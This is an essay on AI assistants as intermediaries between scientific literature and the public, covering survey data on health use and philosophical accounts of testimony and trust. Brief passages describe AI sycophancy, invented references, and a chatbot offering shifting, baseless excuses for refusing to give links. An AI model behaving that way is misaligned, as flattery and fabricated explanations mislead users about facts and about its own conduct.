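# AI assistants as intermediaries between scientific literature and public belief

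## How scientific findings reach the public, and where AI assistants now stand

An AI assistant is a conversational computer system, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions in prose. It uses a large language model, a program that developers train on a great deal of text to continue text, and then train further to answer helpfully. People ask assistants scientific questions, such as whether a drug works, what a blood test means or how fast the sea is rising. Search engines now also place AI-written summaries above their lists of links, so people who never open a chatbot may still read answers from a language model. In both cases, the system is an intermediary between the scientific literature (the papers in which researchers report their studies) and people who want to know what those studies found. Journalists, doctors, teachers and health websites have long played this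 role, and some of them check what they pass on.

### From study to reader by the older route

In a hypothetical study of 800 adults over 60 with mildly raised blood pressure, half switch to a potassium-based salt substitute for six months and half keep their ordinary salt. Blood pressure falls by 4 millimetres of mercury more in the substitute group, a modest difference. The substitute could harm people with kidney disease, because damaged kidneys clear potassium poorly, so the researchers exclude them. The result therefore covers older adults with healthy kidneys over six months, and any step between the study and the reader can lose one of those limits.

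The researchers write a paper and send it to a journal. In peer review, an editor picks a few specialists, who read the manuscript, question the methods and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. Reviewers may notice that a conclusion goes further than the data, or that the paper says too little about kidneys. They seldom see the raw data or rerun the analysis, so they can't easily catch fabrication or errors in the computer code. Many researchers also post a preprint, a version that anyone can read before peer review.

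Once the journal accepts the paper, the university's press office may write a press release. The scientists usually read it first, which offers some protection, but some releases still overstate the findings. A journalist then decides whether to cover the study. A careful science reporter reads the paper and calls an outside specialist, and an editor reads the draft. The story usually names the reporter, and the outlet can print a correction. But many stories get less care. A hurried reporter may simply rewrite the press release, so the finding reaches a larger audience without further scrutiny.

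Findings reach the public more slowly through doctors, since few doctors change their advice because of one trial. Panels of specialists gather the trials on a question, weigh them together and issue guidelines. The doctor works from the guideline and the patient's record, and may know that the patient has failing kidneys, which the reviewers, the press officer and the reporter could not have known.

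Readers do much less of the checking, and most depend on someone earlier in the chain to have done it. The polling company Ipsos reports the United Kingdom's 2025 Public Attitudes to Science survey in *Consumption of science*. Among people who had recently looked for information about science, 87% trusted what they found and 45% made some effort to verify it. Among those who had merely come across such information, 81% trusted it and 31% made some effort to verify it. When Ipsos asked people who thought such information generally true why they thought so, 27% mentioned the scientific process, 22% mentioned particular sources, and 11% mentioned checking for themselves.

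### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers shifts the model toward useful replies. Anything the model can write about salt substitutes without looking it up comes from these weights. A model can reproduce some often-repeated passages word for word, but its weights are not a library of papers and ordinarily contain no record of which document a sentence is based on.

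Retrieval means looking up documents when a question is asked and basing the answer on them. Software turns the question into one or more searches, fetches pages and puts passages from them into the text that the model continues. The model then computes the probability of an answer given both the question and the documents, rather than the question alone. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, which still affect how the passages turn into prose and fill in whatever the passages leave out. The switch to retrieval is fairly recent for many users. *Exploring temporal and cross-national patterns*, a survey study of people in seven countries by Greussing, Guenther and colleagues, described the free ChatGPT of 2024 as only as current as its training data, at a time when web browsing was beginning to make the competing assistants more alike.

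Training and retrieval can point to different answers for several reasons. If the model's training text ends in January and the journal retracts the salt trial in March (formally withdraws it as unreliable), the model's weights still reflect the finding, but a search may find the retraction notice. A claim repeated on thousands of older pages strongly influences training, whereas a search for recent work may return the one new trial that contradicts it. That trial is not necessarily right, since a single surprising result is often the weaker evidence. A search can also go wrong by ranking a supplement seller's page above a medical guideline that the training text covered well.

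When a retrieved page conflicts with what the model learned in training, the answer may follow either one or blend them, and the reader usually cannot tell which has happened. A link lets the reader open the page and compare, but the page may not support the sentence beside the link.

### The same finding by way of an assistant

The salt trial still goes through peer review. The paper then joins an assistant's training text, or the pages its search can reach, along with the preprint, the press release, and news stories, blog posts and forum threads about the trial. Peer review covered only the paper. Assistants therefore draw on much of the same material that carried findings to the public before, and what an assistant says about salt may come from a hurried rewrite of a press release.

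No reporter asks an outside specialist about an AI assistant's answer, and no editor approves it before the user reads it. Developers check the system as a whole by testing it on sets of questions, training it to add cautions and setting rules for medical topics. A fix at that level can affect every later conversation, which no newspaper editor could achieve, but it cannot ensure that a particular answer includes a needed warning, such as one about kidneys.

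A newspaper prints the same story for everybody, but a reader can ask an assistant, "I'm 71 and my kidneys are poor, does this apply to me?" The assistant may then supply a warning that the newspaper cut. It may also omit the warning if the reader does not mention their kidneys because they do not know that kidneys matter. An assistant has no patient record unless the user provides one. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that 41% of people who had used AI for health in the past year had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes, or 13% of all adults.

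AI assistants also change who chooses the sources. Greussing, Guenther and colleagues (2025), in *The perception and use of generative AI for science-related information search*, pointed out that a search engine offers a range of sources to pick from, while ChatGPT gives a single reply fitted to the query. They also distinguished generative AI, which composes the message itself, from media that mainly carry what people have written. Agergaard, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust and Literacy in Engagement With Generative AI and Science Information*, likewise treated it as both an intermediary and a communicator that shapes scientific content as well as transmitting it. The difference from older media is one of degree, because journalists also compose messages and search engines have always ranked sources. But a person looking at a list of search results can see that there are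 several sources and may notice when they disagree.

### Who asks assistants about health

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. Of all adults, 42% used chatbots to search for information and 20% to get medical advice. A larger share, 60%, said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did.

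Chatbots are one of several sources people use for health information. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reported a Pew survey of 5,111 adults from October 2025. In it, 22% got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, the lowest figure among the seven sources listed. The figures for the other sources were 85% for health care providers, 66% for people with a similar health problem, 60% for major health websites, 46% for news organisations, 45% for government health agencies and 36% for social media. Nearly three-quarters of adults used three or more of these sources at least sometimes, so an assistant's answer is often one of several accounts a person sees on the same topic.

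Later surveys gave higher figures. In KFF's poll of 1,343 adults in February and March 2026, 32% had asked AI for physical or mental health advice in the past year, compared with 80% who had asked a professional and 68% who had used a search engine. KFF added that many search engine users were probably getting AI-written health information without looking for it. In Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

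Pew's 22% and 34% come from different questions, so the gap between them can't be read as eight months of growth. In October, Pew asked how often people used chatbots, and the 22% excludes the 18% who answered "rarely". In June, it offered eight specific reasons and counted anyone who chose at least one. KFF (2026) provides better evidence of a trend. Its May 2026 poll of 2,480 adults found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Still, 71% used it only occasionally or never.

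A quarter of US adults told Pew that they used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and Kikuchi and colleagues found that similar shares used them to understand lab results or to learn more about a treatment or a doctor's diagnosis. Speed was a reason for 28% and low cost for 22%, while 15% wanted help deciding whether to see a doctor. Use was more common among adults under 50, college graduates, people with higher incomes and Asian Americans.

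A doctor can still check what an AI assistant says if people follow up with one. KFF found that 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. For mental health the share was 42%. West Health (2026) surveyed more than 5,500 US adults with the pollster Gallup in late 2025 and similarly found that more than half of recent users turned to AI before or after seeing a doctor. Many health questions need no appointment, so failing to follow up is not necessarily a bad sign. Gallup's finding that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a provider in the past 30 days because of what the AI told them is more telling. Few people start with an assistant. When YouGov asked Americans where they go first for health information, 8% named AI tools, 24% a search engine and 22% a professional.

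Some people who use AI for health questions have limited access to a doctor. Among the AI health users KFF surveyed, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for using AI, and 18% said that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, rising to 38% among users under 30. For these users, the realistic alternative to AI may be a search engine, a relative or nothing, so comparing AI with a good doctor does not reflect the choice they have.

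### Science beyond health

Data on the rest of science are much thinner. The main source is the seven-country project, which surveyed people in Australia, Denmark, Germany, Israel, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. In July and August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, 13% of the 4,320 respondents used it regularly. Two-thirds of those regular users, or 9% of all respondents, had used it to search for science-related information. Countries differed widely. In Taiwan, 26% of respondents were regular users and 84% of those users had searched for science-related information, while in Australia the figures were 9% and 53%. By Greussing and colleagues' counts, regular users who had done such searches made up about one in five Taiwanese respondents and one in 23 Australian respondents.

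A year later, the share using ChatGPT for science had risen to 19% of 4,449 respondents. The rise came from growth in the number of regular users, since the proportion of them who asked about science fell from 67% to 62%. People who used ChatGPT this way also came across science news more often than non-users did, and Greussing and colleagues concluded that it was adding to people's existing sources more than reaching a new audience. These figures call for some caution because the respondents came from opt-in online panels, each year had a fresh sample, and the number of regular users in any one country was small. They also date from 2024, before AI summaries and web browsing had become ordinary parts of search.

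More recent surveys rarely separate science from other kinds of information. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covers several countries, found that 24% of respondents used generative AI weekly to seek information, more than double the previous year's figure, and 6% used it weekly for news. How many of the 24% asked about scientific topics such as climate, vaccines or physics is unknown. In Britain, Ipsos compared traditional media, social media and YouTube, and conversation with friends and family as sources of information about science, but none of its headline results concerns AI assistants.

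The imbalance matters because findings about how people use health answers may not carry over to other fields. A patient who doubts an assistant's account of a salt substitute can raise it at the next appointment, but hardly anyone has a climate scientist or a geneticist to consult.

Someone who asks an assistant about the salt trial faces a problem of warranted trust, which is whether she has good reason to believe the answer, given how reliable the system is and how much she can know about its reliability. Correction is a second problem, because if the journal retracts the trial, or if the answer left out the warning about kidneys, somebody has to notice, and the news has to reach people who read the answer weeks ago. The third problem is disagreement among specialists. They may differ over how much salt substitutes help, and the assistant may tell her so, give only one side, or describe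 an even split when nearly all of them agree.

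## Whether an AI answer counts as testimony

Someone who wants to know whether a salt substitute is safe can't run the trial herself, so she has to rely on a source such as a doctor, a newspaper or an AI assistant. Philosophers use "testimony" for anything a hearer is told and relies on for a belief, not only for what witnesses say in court. Their detailed accounts of when testimony gives people knowledge were developed with human speakers in mind. If an assistant's answer is testimony too, those accounts apply to it. If it is more like a thermometer reading, the user may need a different kind of reason to believe it, and different people may be responsible for a mistake.

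### Why people take science on trust

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) listed some beliefs he held without evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them, but not for all, because there is too much of it and much of it takes special training to understand.

Hardwig uses two people to explain how such beliefs can still be rational. A has evidence for a claim. B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. In the salt trial, A is the research team and B is a patient. The patient's reasons concern the team, for instance that its members have the right training and carried out a long, systematic inquiry. They aren't evidence about salt. He pointed out that B's discovery that A has evidence doesn't strengthen the case for the claim, and that a chain of people relying on one another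 has to end with somebody who has the evidence. A patient may trust a doctor who trusts a guideline panel that trusts the trial team, but the trial team must have measured people's blood pressure.

Hardwig thought a person could rationally believe something on an expert's word even if she could never do the research, judge its quality or follow the reasoning. He rejected the advice that a responsible person should always think for herself, because anyone who did so would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts. He argued that scientists depend on each other in the same way. A cardiologist on a salt trial relies on a statistician for the analysis, and the statistician relies on a laboratory for the potassium measurements.

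### How someone's word can give knowledge

Hardwig's explanation requires B to have good reasons for trusting A, but philosophers disagree about how strong those reasons must be. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes a global version, which requires reasons to think that people's reports are generally reliable, from a local one, which requires reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion.

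Elizabeth Fricker defends local reductionism, and DuVall's master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (2026), summarises her 1994 account. The hearer looks for the best explanation of why the speaker said what she did, and trusts her if the explanation is that she is sincere and competent on the subject. If a friend reports a flying saucer, for example, the hearer considers whether she is joking, mistaken or right. Critics find this too demanding. Small children learn from their parents even though they lack the experience to judge their parents' reliability, and a traveller can apparently learn the way to her hotel from a stranger she knows almost nothing about.

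C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge take the opposite view, that hearers are entitled to believe what people tell them unless they have good reason for doubt. Coady argued that nobody could establish the general reliability of testimony without relying on testimony, since one person can check only a tiny part of what others have told her. Burge argued that an intelligible statement, presented as true, indicates a rational source, and that a rational source is a source of truth unless something suggests otherwise. Critics usually object that this view permits gullibility, because it would let someone believe an anonymous blogger simply because she knew nothing against him.

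Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman hold the assurance view, on which a person who tells you something gives you her word and takes responsibility for its truth. That assurance is your reason to believe her, and it goes beyond the evidence she would provide by letting a fact slip. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists the view among the reasons to demand less of hearers, which makes sense if the speaker has taken on some of the responsibility.

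Jennifer Lackey objected that an eavesdropper, whom nobody has assured of anything, seems to learn just as much from the same words. On her account, the statement must be reliable, whatever the speaker believes. The hearer also needs some positive reasons to accept it, though weaker ones than Fricker requires. Lackey supported that requirement with the case of a notebook dropped by aliens and written in what looks like English. The finder has no particular reason to doubt its contents, but she has no idea whether aliens write truthfully.

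### The vouching argument

AI assistants don't fit easily into any of this. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, found three grounds on which mainstream theories exclude them. An assistant has no intention to tell anyone anything, nobody can assess it as a rational and responsible agent, and it can't be an object of the kind of trust that a person can betray. Responsibility matters most to someone who has received a wrong answer, and it leads to the following argument:

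1. People gain testimonial knowledge only from a speaker who can vouch for the claim and whom others can hold responsible if it is false.
2. An AI assistant cannot vouch for a claim, and nobody can hold it responsible.
3. So what people learn from an AI assistant is not testimonial knowledge.

Even if an AI assistant's answers are not testimony, people could still learn from them, as they learn the temperature from a thermometer. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that the difference matters because readers want a person who publicly asserts something to stake some reputation on it. Two identical texts may therefore deserve different reactions if different processes produced them.

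### Whether testimonial knowledge needs someone to vouch

On the assurance view, it matters whether an AI answer counts as testimony, because the speaker's assurance gives the hearer a reason to believe. The other accounts offer less support for thinking it matters. Fricker does hold that a person who tells you something is responsible for its truth, and she calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony". But she also holds that a passenger who learns that the voice is automated loses none of her basis for believing it. The passenger still knows when the train leaves, and the only change is in what we call her way of knowing it.

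Diaries are a difficult case for anyone who thinks testimony requires vouching. Coady counted reading another person's diary as learning from testimony, and Lackey used the example of Sylvia Plath's diaries, published after her death. Plath did not vouch for her diaries to any reader and cannot now answer for an error, yet a biographer can learn from them. Defenders of the assurance view can say that the biographer treats the diary as evidence, as a detective treats a footprint. That reply is consistent, but it excludes a great deal of ordinary reading from testimony.

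Lackey's best-known case concerns Stella, a teacher who is a creationist by faith. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports evolution, and she thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. She consults reliable books, prepares careful notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils believe her. Lackey concludes that the pupils know this, although Stella doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it herself.

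Some philosophers resist Lackey's verdict by arguing that the knowledge belongs to the writers of the books and Stella only passes it on. Even if Lackey is right, the case shows only that a speaker need not believe what she says. Stella can still vouch for her lesson by putting her standing as a teacher behind it, and parents could complain to her or to the school if she taught nonsense. Testing whether vouching matters requires a case in which the speaker neither believes what she says nor vouches for it.

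### From the teacher to a language model

Suppose first that Stella stops doing her own research and reads out notes by a biologist. The pupils still learn about *Homo erectus*. The lesson's accuracy now comes from the biologist, but Stella tells the class the same thing and remains answerable for it. Suppose next that the school records the lesson and plays it when she is away. The pupils can no longer question her, but the recording is still her testimony, which they hear later.

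Then the school replaces the recording with a program that fits entries from a database, all checked by biologists, to each pupil's question. Freiman describes a real system of roughly this kind, a virtual assistant called Helen that used World Health Organization data to report how many COVID-19 vaccine doses had been given so far. No person had thought of the particular sentence Helen gave or decided to send it.

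The verdict on the assurance view is different here. The biologists vouch for the database in general, as a publisher vouches for an almanac, but nobody has vouched to a pupil for this sentence. By Lackey's standard, the sentences are as reliable as before, since they are just as likely to be true. Even so, she would not call them testimony, because she holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons, who have intentions, desires and motives. Freiman notes that without this requirement her definition of testifying could include machines, since it covers any act of communication that the audience reasonably takes to convey the information. On Lackey's account, the pupils therefore no longer receive testimony, but the reliability that she thinks gave them knowledge remains.

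Finally, a language model replaces the database. Nobody can check its sentences beforehand, because they don't exist until a pupil asks. The answer about *Homo erectus* will probably be right, because so many texts contain the same information, but an answer about potassium and a rare kidney disorder may not be. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report that critics argue such models are probably reliable only on subjects their training data covers well.

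Stella also had a policy of teaching what the evidence supports, and she would have followed it on a new topic or with a creationist pupil. Training a model to give correct answers may produce a similar policy, but developers can't assume that the model follows it everywhere. A sycophantic model, one that tends to agree with its users, might give the creationist pupil a different answer. Another pupil's true answer would then depend on how she asked, to an extent she couldn't know. By Lackey's standard, the verdict changes at this step for some models and questions but not others, and developers need testing to find out which.

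Stella never believed the lesson she taught. Anyone who accepts that her pupils learned from her therefore can't dismiss an assistant's answer merely because the assistant has no beliefs.

### Whether an AI assistant can vouch

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for a system to make assertions. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents who deal with it must be able to sanction it. A language model that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness, or for keeping to source documents, may give its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that the model still fails the second. They regard assertion as a social practice in which participants must be open to penalties for breaking the rules. A doctor who keeps giving false information loses patients, reputation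 and perhaps her licence. If a model does the same, developers can retrain it and users can abandon it, but it is hard to see what the model itself would lose.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that the company behind an assistant can't answer for what the assistant says, because an assertion creates an obligation between particular parties. If I tell you that the bank opens on Sundays, I am responsible to you for that being true, and you can complain to me if it isn't. A user who is given the wrong time for a film will likewise complain to the assistant, which may produce an apology but doesn't seem capable of owing anybody anything. In Löhr's view, we must either conclude that chatbots don't really speak or broaden our notion of responsibility to cover them, and Löhr prefers the second option. *Chatting with Bots* takes a middle position and treats chatbots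 as "proto-assertors", whose outputs fall short of full assertion.

Companies and professionals can vouch for particular answers, even if Löhr is right that a company can't take over the assistant's side of the conversation. Butlin and Viebahn call this proxy assertion, in which a person uses AI-generated text to assert something. A kidney specialist who has an assistant draft a leaflet for patients, then checks and signs it, has vouched for its contents. A hospital that puts an assistant on its website and invites patients to rely on it has arguably done something similar, though nobody there has read the answers. The developer of a general-purpose assistant has done much less to vouch for its answers, and usually warns that they may contain mistakes.

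The argument's claim that current assistants can't vouch in their own right is fairly secure, but its claim that testimonial knowledge requires vouching is much weaker, because only the assurance view makes vouching essential. People who reject that view have little reason to accept the argument's conclusion, though they may have other reasons to deny that assistants testify.

### Other ways to understand an AI answer

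One alternative is to treat the assistant as an instrument. Ernest Sosa, a philosopher of knowledge, described a thermometer or calculator as answering our questions, and as reliable if it would tend to answer them correctly. People can rely on a thermometer without deciding whether it is sincere. Heersmink and colleagues take a similar position, calling chatbots "surrogate experts" that can't testify themselves but can direct people to what real experts have said. But a thermometer measures one quantity over a range that its maker can state, whereas an assistant answers questions on almost anything. With most instruments, some expert also understands the mechanism well enough to assure users that it is working properly. Heersmink and colleagues, following Jumbly Grindrod, argue that nobody can give that blanket assurance for a large language model, and Grindrod calls the result an "epistemic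 responsibility gap".

Another possibility is that the assistant relays other people's testimony. As Freiman says, when a phone reads out a text message from your brother, you are relying on your brother. An assistant that quotes a kidney charity's warning and links to the page comes close to this. But much of what assistants produce isn't anyone's testimony. In March 2023, ChatGPT dated the Mona Lisa to the nineteenth century, although its training data included Wikipedia, which has the right date. That August, Heersmink and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a short essay with references on a topic in the philosophy of mind, and one of the references was to a journal article that doesn't exist. Later assistants look up far more of what they report, so the idea of relayed testimony fits them better, but an answer that merges five pages may still contain a claim found in none of them.

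Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that chatbot users engage in make-believe, treating the text as if somebody had asserted it. This is meant to explain how people learn from chatbots even though most major theories of meaning seem to imply that the outputs are meaningless. On those theories, words mean something because a speaker intends to communicate, follows the conventions of a language or stands in the right causal relation to the things spoken of, and chatbots appear to do none of these. Users can make believe in this way without being confused about what a chatbot is. In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described how his secretary, who knew that his program ELIZA was only a program, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum saw this as a sign of delusion, but Mallory compares her to a theatregoer who cries when a character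 dies.

Make-believe can also be a way of learning facts. Someone who reads that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot learns where it is by imagining Italy as a boot. Similarly, a person who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" learns a fact by pretending that someone has told her, which Mallory calls quasi-testimony.

Mallory's make-believe account fits casual use better than medical use. A frightened patient asking about her blood test probably doesn't feel that she is pretending, and Mallory accepts that some users mistake a bot for a person. The account also assumes that the outputs mean nothing, which is open to dispute. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the dispute over whether these models have human-like linguistic capacities to deep disagreements about language and cognition. Mallory deliberately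 leaves reliability to a separate inquiry, so the account explains how a user can learn from Siri but not why she shouldn't consult a Ouija board.

Freiman proposes a new category, "AI-testimony". A person gains knowledge this way if an AI system generates and delivers a true claim with no other human directly involved, the output states the claim or allows her to infer it, and she experiences the output much as she would a human's testimony. This definition avoids attributing intentions to the machine. But it doesn't require the system to be reliable, so a lucky guess by a very poor chatbot would satisfy it, even though lucky guesses are a standard example of true beliefs that aren't knowledge. The definition describes where a belief came from better than it explains what makes the belief knowledge.

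In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that new categories help much with the practical questions. Bell suggests treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, the way scientists reason from a model, while keeping track of where the likeness fails. For example, one can compare an assistant's record on drug interactions with a pharmacist's, but the comparison doesn't show whether the assistant can make amends.

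### Who answers for an error, and what reason a user needs

Suppose an assistant tells a woman with failing kidneys that a potassium-based salt substitute is safe for her, and she becomes ill. If the assistant accurately repeated a supplement seller's page, the seller made a false claim and bears much of the blame. If the page was right and the assistant misreported it, the companies that built and supplied the system may be responsible. On the instrument reading, they may have sold a defective product or failed to disclose its limits. On Mallory's account, the speaker is fictional, so it can't be held responsible. Freiman assigns responsibility to the people and institutions behind the technology, but leaves open how to divide it among the many who contributed.

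None of these readings makes the assistant itself responsible. They differ over whether the people behind it made a false statement or supplied a faulty product, and the woman would need to prove different things in each case. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell ask whether there is, or could be, a legal duty on the companies that provide the models to make them tell the truth. They are particularly concerned with "careless speech", plausible and confident answers that contain subtle inaccuracies, because the harm builds up over time.

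The choice also affects what the woman should know before believing the answer. If a stranger on a train had told her the same thing, Burge would let her believe it unless something seemed wrong, while Fricker would have her consider whether the stranger was sincere and knew about kidneys. Heersmink and colleagues warn that an assistant's answers look like testimony and so invite the same treatment. A fluent, confident explanation is a weak sign of competence in a person, but language models can be equally fluent when they are wrong. DuVall concludes that models can qualify as credible experts under the right conditions, but that nobody is justified in believing a claim merely because a model produced it.

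Hardwig's formula needs a small change here, because it requires B to have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, and an assistant may have no reasons at all. The woman instead needs good reason to believe that the process behind the answer reliably reflects what people with evidence have found. Her reasons could come from tests of the same model on similar questions. Alvin Goldman's tests for choosing between human experts may also help her, although Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that chatbots pose a new challenge for the strategies people use with familiar sources.

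She could also ask for something to check. *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (2026) proposes that automated answers used in public justification should rest on grounds that people can challenge, not on confidence alone. For the salt substitute, the assistant might link to the guideline on potassium and kidney disease. If she finds the warning there, she has the word of the specialists who wrote it, so she no longer has to settle what kind of speaker the assistant is.

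## What would give a layperson good reason to trust an assistant

Suppose two women with failing kidneys ask an assistant about a potassium-based salt substitute, and it correctly tells them both to avoid it. Ann believes the answer because she believes everything the assistant tells her. Beth believes it because she has read that kidney specialists asked the assistant several hundred questions and found few mistakes. Only Beth's trust is warranted, because only she has good reason to think the assistant is reliable. Ann was right this time, but she would have believed a wrong answer just as readily.

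Warranted trust can still turn out badly, since Beth might have received one of the assistant's few mistakes. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, sets out Ernest Sosa's two conditions for justified reliance on an instrument. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have a non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as having seen it work repeatedly or heard from others that it does. Ann fails the second condition however reliable the assistant is. Beth would fail the first if the assistant was often wrong about kidneys and the specialists had missed this through careless testing, although nobody could blame her for believing them.

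### What a novice can find out about an expert

Hardwig described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice facing two experts who disagree could do better than blind reliance. He compared the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can still find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice might have: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by other experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

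Novices can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because only specialists can check much of it. But they may notice when one side of a debate answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman counted this as some evidence of greater expertise. He counted quick, smooth replies as much weaker evidence, because a well-coached witness can give them too. An assistant's fluency is hardly evidence at all. Magnus explains that people who can write like a physicist have usually learned some physics, but a language model need not have. An assistant can also write a polished case for either side of a question, so if one side's objections go unanswered, that may only reflect how the user asked. Users can still check the parts of an argument that need no expertise. For example, if the assistant says that the substitute contains potassium, Beth can check this by reading the packet.

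Agreement from other experts is weaker evidence if they are merely repeating one another, so asking the same assistant three times adds little. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that such agreement is always weaker evidence. Magnus wonders why anyone who plans to consult traditional sources would bother with a chatbot. One answer is that the chatbot may find the right guideline quickly, and a match between its answer and the guideline is some evidence that the answer is right, because the panel that wrote the guideline reached its view without the chatbot.

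Goldman treated credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners pass trainees who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. By 2023, as Heersmink and colleagues noted, ChatGPT had passed legal and medical exams, and GPT-4 had outscored most human candidates. Doctors who pass an exam also have years of supervised practice, and those who score well usually know what to ask a patient, but a model with a high score may not. Exam questions supply the relevant facts, while a real user may not mention a kidney problem. A benchmark score is therefore good evidence of how well an assistant answers similar questions, but much weaker evidence of how well it would explain a trial published last month.

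To illustrate the effect of interests, Goldman cited a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. AI companies have commercial interests too, but these seldom favour a particular answer about, say, salt. They are more likely to affect how an assistant answers, because a company gains when users come back, and users may like answers that are confident or agree with them. The drug example is more relevant to questions about the company's own products or its advertisers' goods. On most scientific questions, knowing who owns the assistant does little to help a user decide whether to trust its answer.

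Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, but he questioned how a novice could assess one. He answered that a claim only experts can judge today may become obvious to anybody later. His example was a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, which hardly anyone can check now but anyone there could check on the day. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special competence, even if the novice has no idea how it works. The same is true of a mechanic whose repairs keep succeeding, because there are too many possible faults to keep guessing the right one.

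Users can judge an assistant this way when they ask it why a washing machine won't drain. Most answers about science can't be checked so easily. A person's blood pressure can vary from day to day by more than the average effect in the salt trial, so a user who switches to the substitute can't tell from her own readings whether the assistant was right.

Researchers can establish an assistant's track record for a layperson by testing it on hundreds of questions, which would be hard to do with a family doctor. Their results apply to the version they tested and may not hold for later ones. ChatGPT misdated the Mona Lisa in March 2023, but gave the date as 1502 when Heersmink and colleagues asked again in July. As Magnus points out, when a chatbot stops making a mistake, it may have improved generally, or its developers may have fixed only that answer.

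### Public signs of trustworthy science

Elizabeth Anderson was more optimistic than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argued that anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge whether scientists deserve trust and whether they agree, without having to judge the science. A Reuters Institute paper for journalists (2026) still presents her criteria as an aid to deciding whom to trust.

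Anderson's criteria for individuals cover expertise, honesty and responsibility:

- **Expertise** rises from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to researchers who publish in the field and finally its leaders.
- **Honesty** is in doubt if someone has a conflict of interest, has faked data or plagiarised, quotes selectively, or keeps citing research that doesn't support the claim.
- **Responsibility** means answering to other researchers, by submitting work to peer review and responding to objections.

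She illustrated the last of these with someone who denies evolution and says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A layperson who knows nothing about whales can still see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist.

The layperson then looks for a consensus in reviews of the literature, surveys of experts and statements by scientific bodies. Anderson tried this on climate change, using only what someone could reach from the first few results of a Google search. Through Wikipedia, she found a survey of papers in which 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming and none rejected it, and another survey in which 97% of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly. Wikipedia also helped her assess a petition against the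 consensus with a claimed 31,072 signatures, only 1,400 of them from people who claimed a PhD in a climate-related subject.

Anderson accepted that many people who could make these judgments don't. She cited an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people read about highly credentialed scientists who called global warming a high risk. Among participants with egalitarian and communitarian values, 89% considered these scientists trustworthy experts, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values.

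Anderson's criteria for individuals transfer poorly to assistants. An assistant has no place on the ladder of expertise, because it has not trained in a field or published research. Inventing references would ruin a scientist's reputation for honesty, but when an assistant does it, this is evidence of unreliability rather than a wish to deceive. The responsibility test is too easy to pass, because assistants nearly always respond to an objection. *Chatbot apologies* describes an exchange from November 2024 in which the model Llama 3.1 70B said it couldn't provide links because of copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse a source. When the user objected that these excuses made no sense, it said that its training data contained no web addresses. Unlike the denier in her example, the model did respond to the objection, but the user had no better reason to believe the new excuse than the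 old ones.

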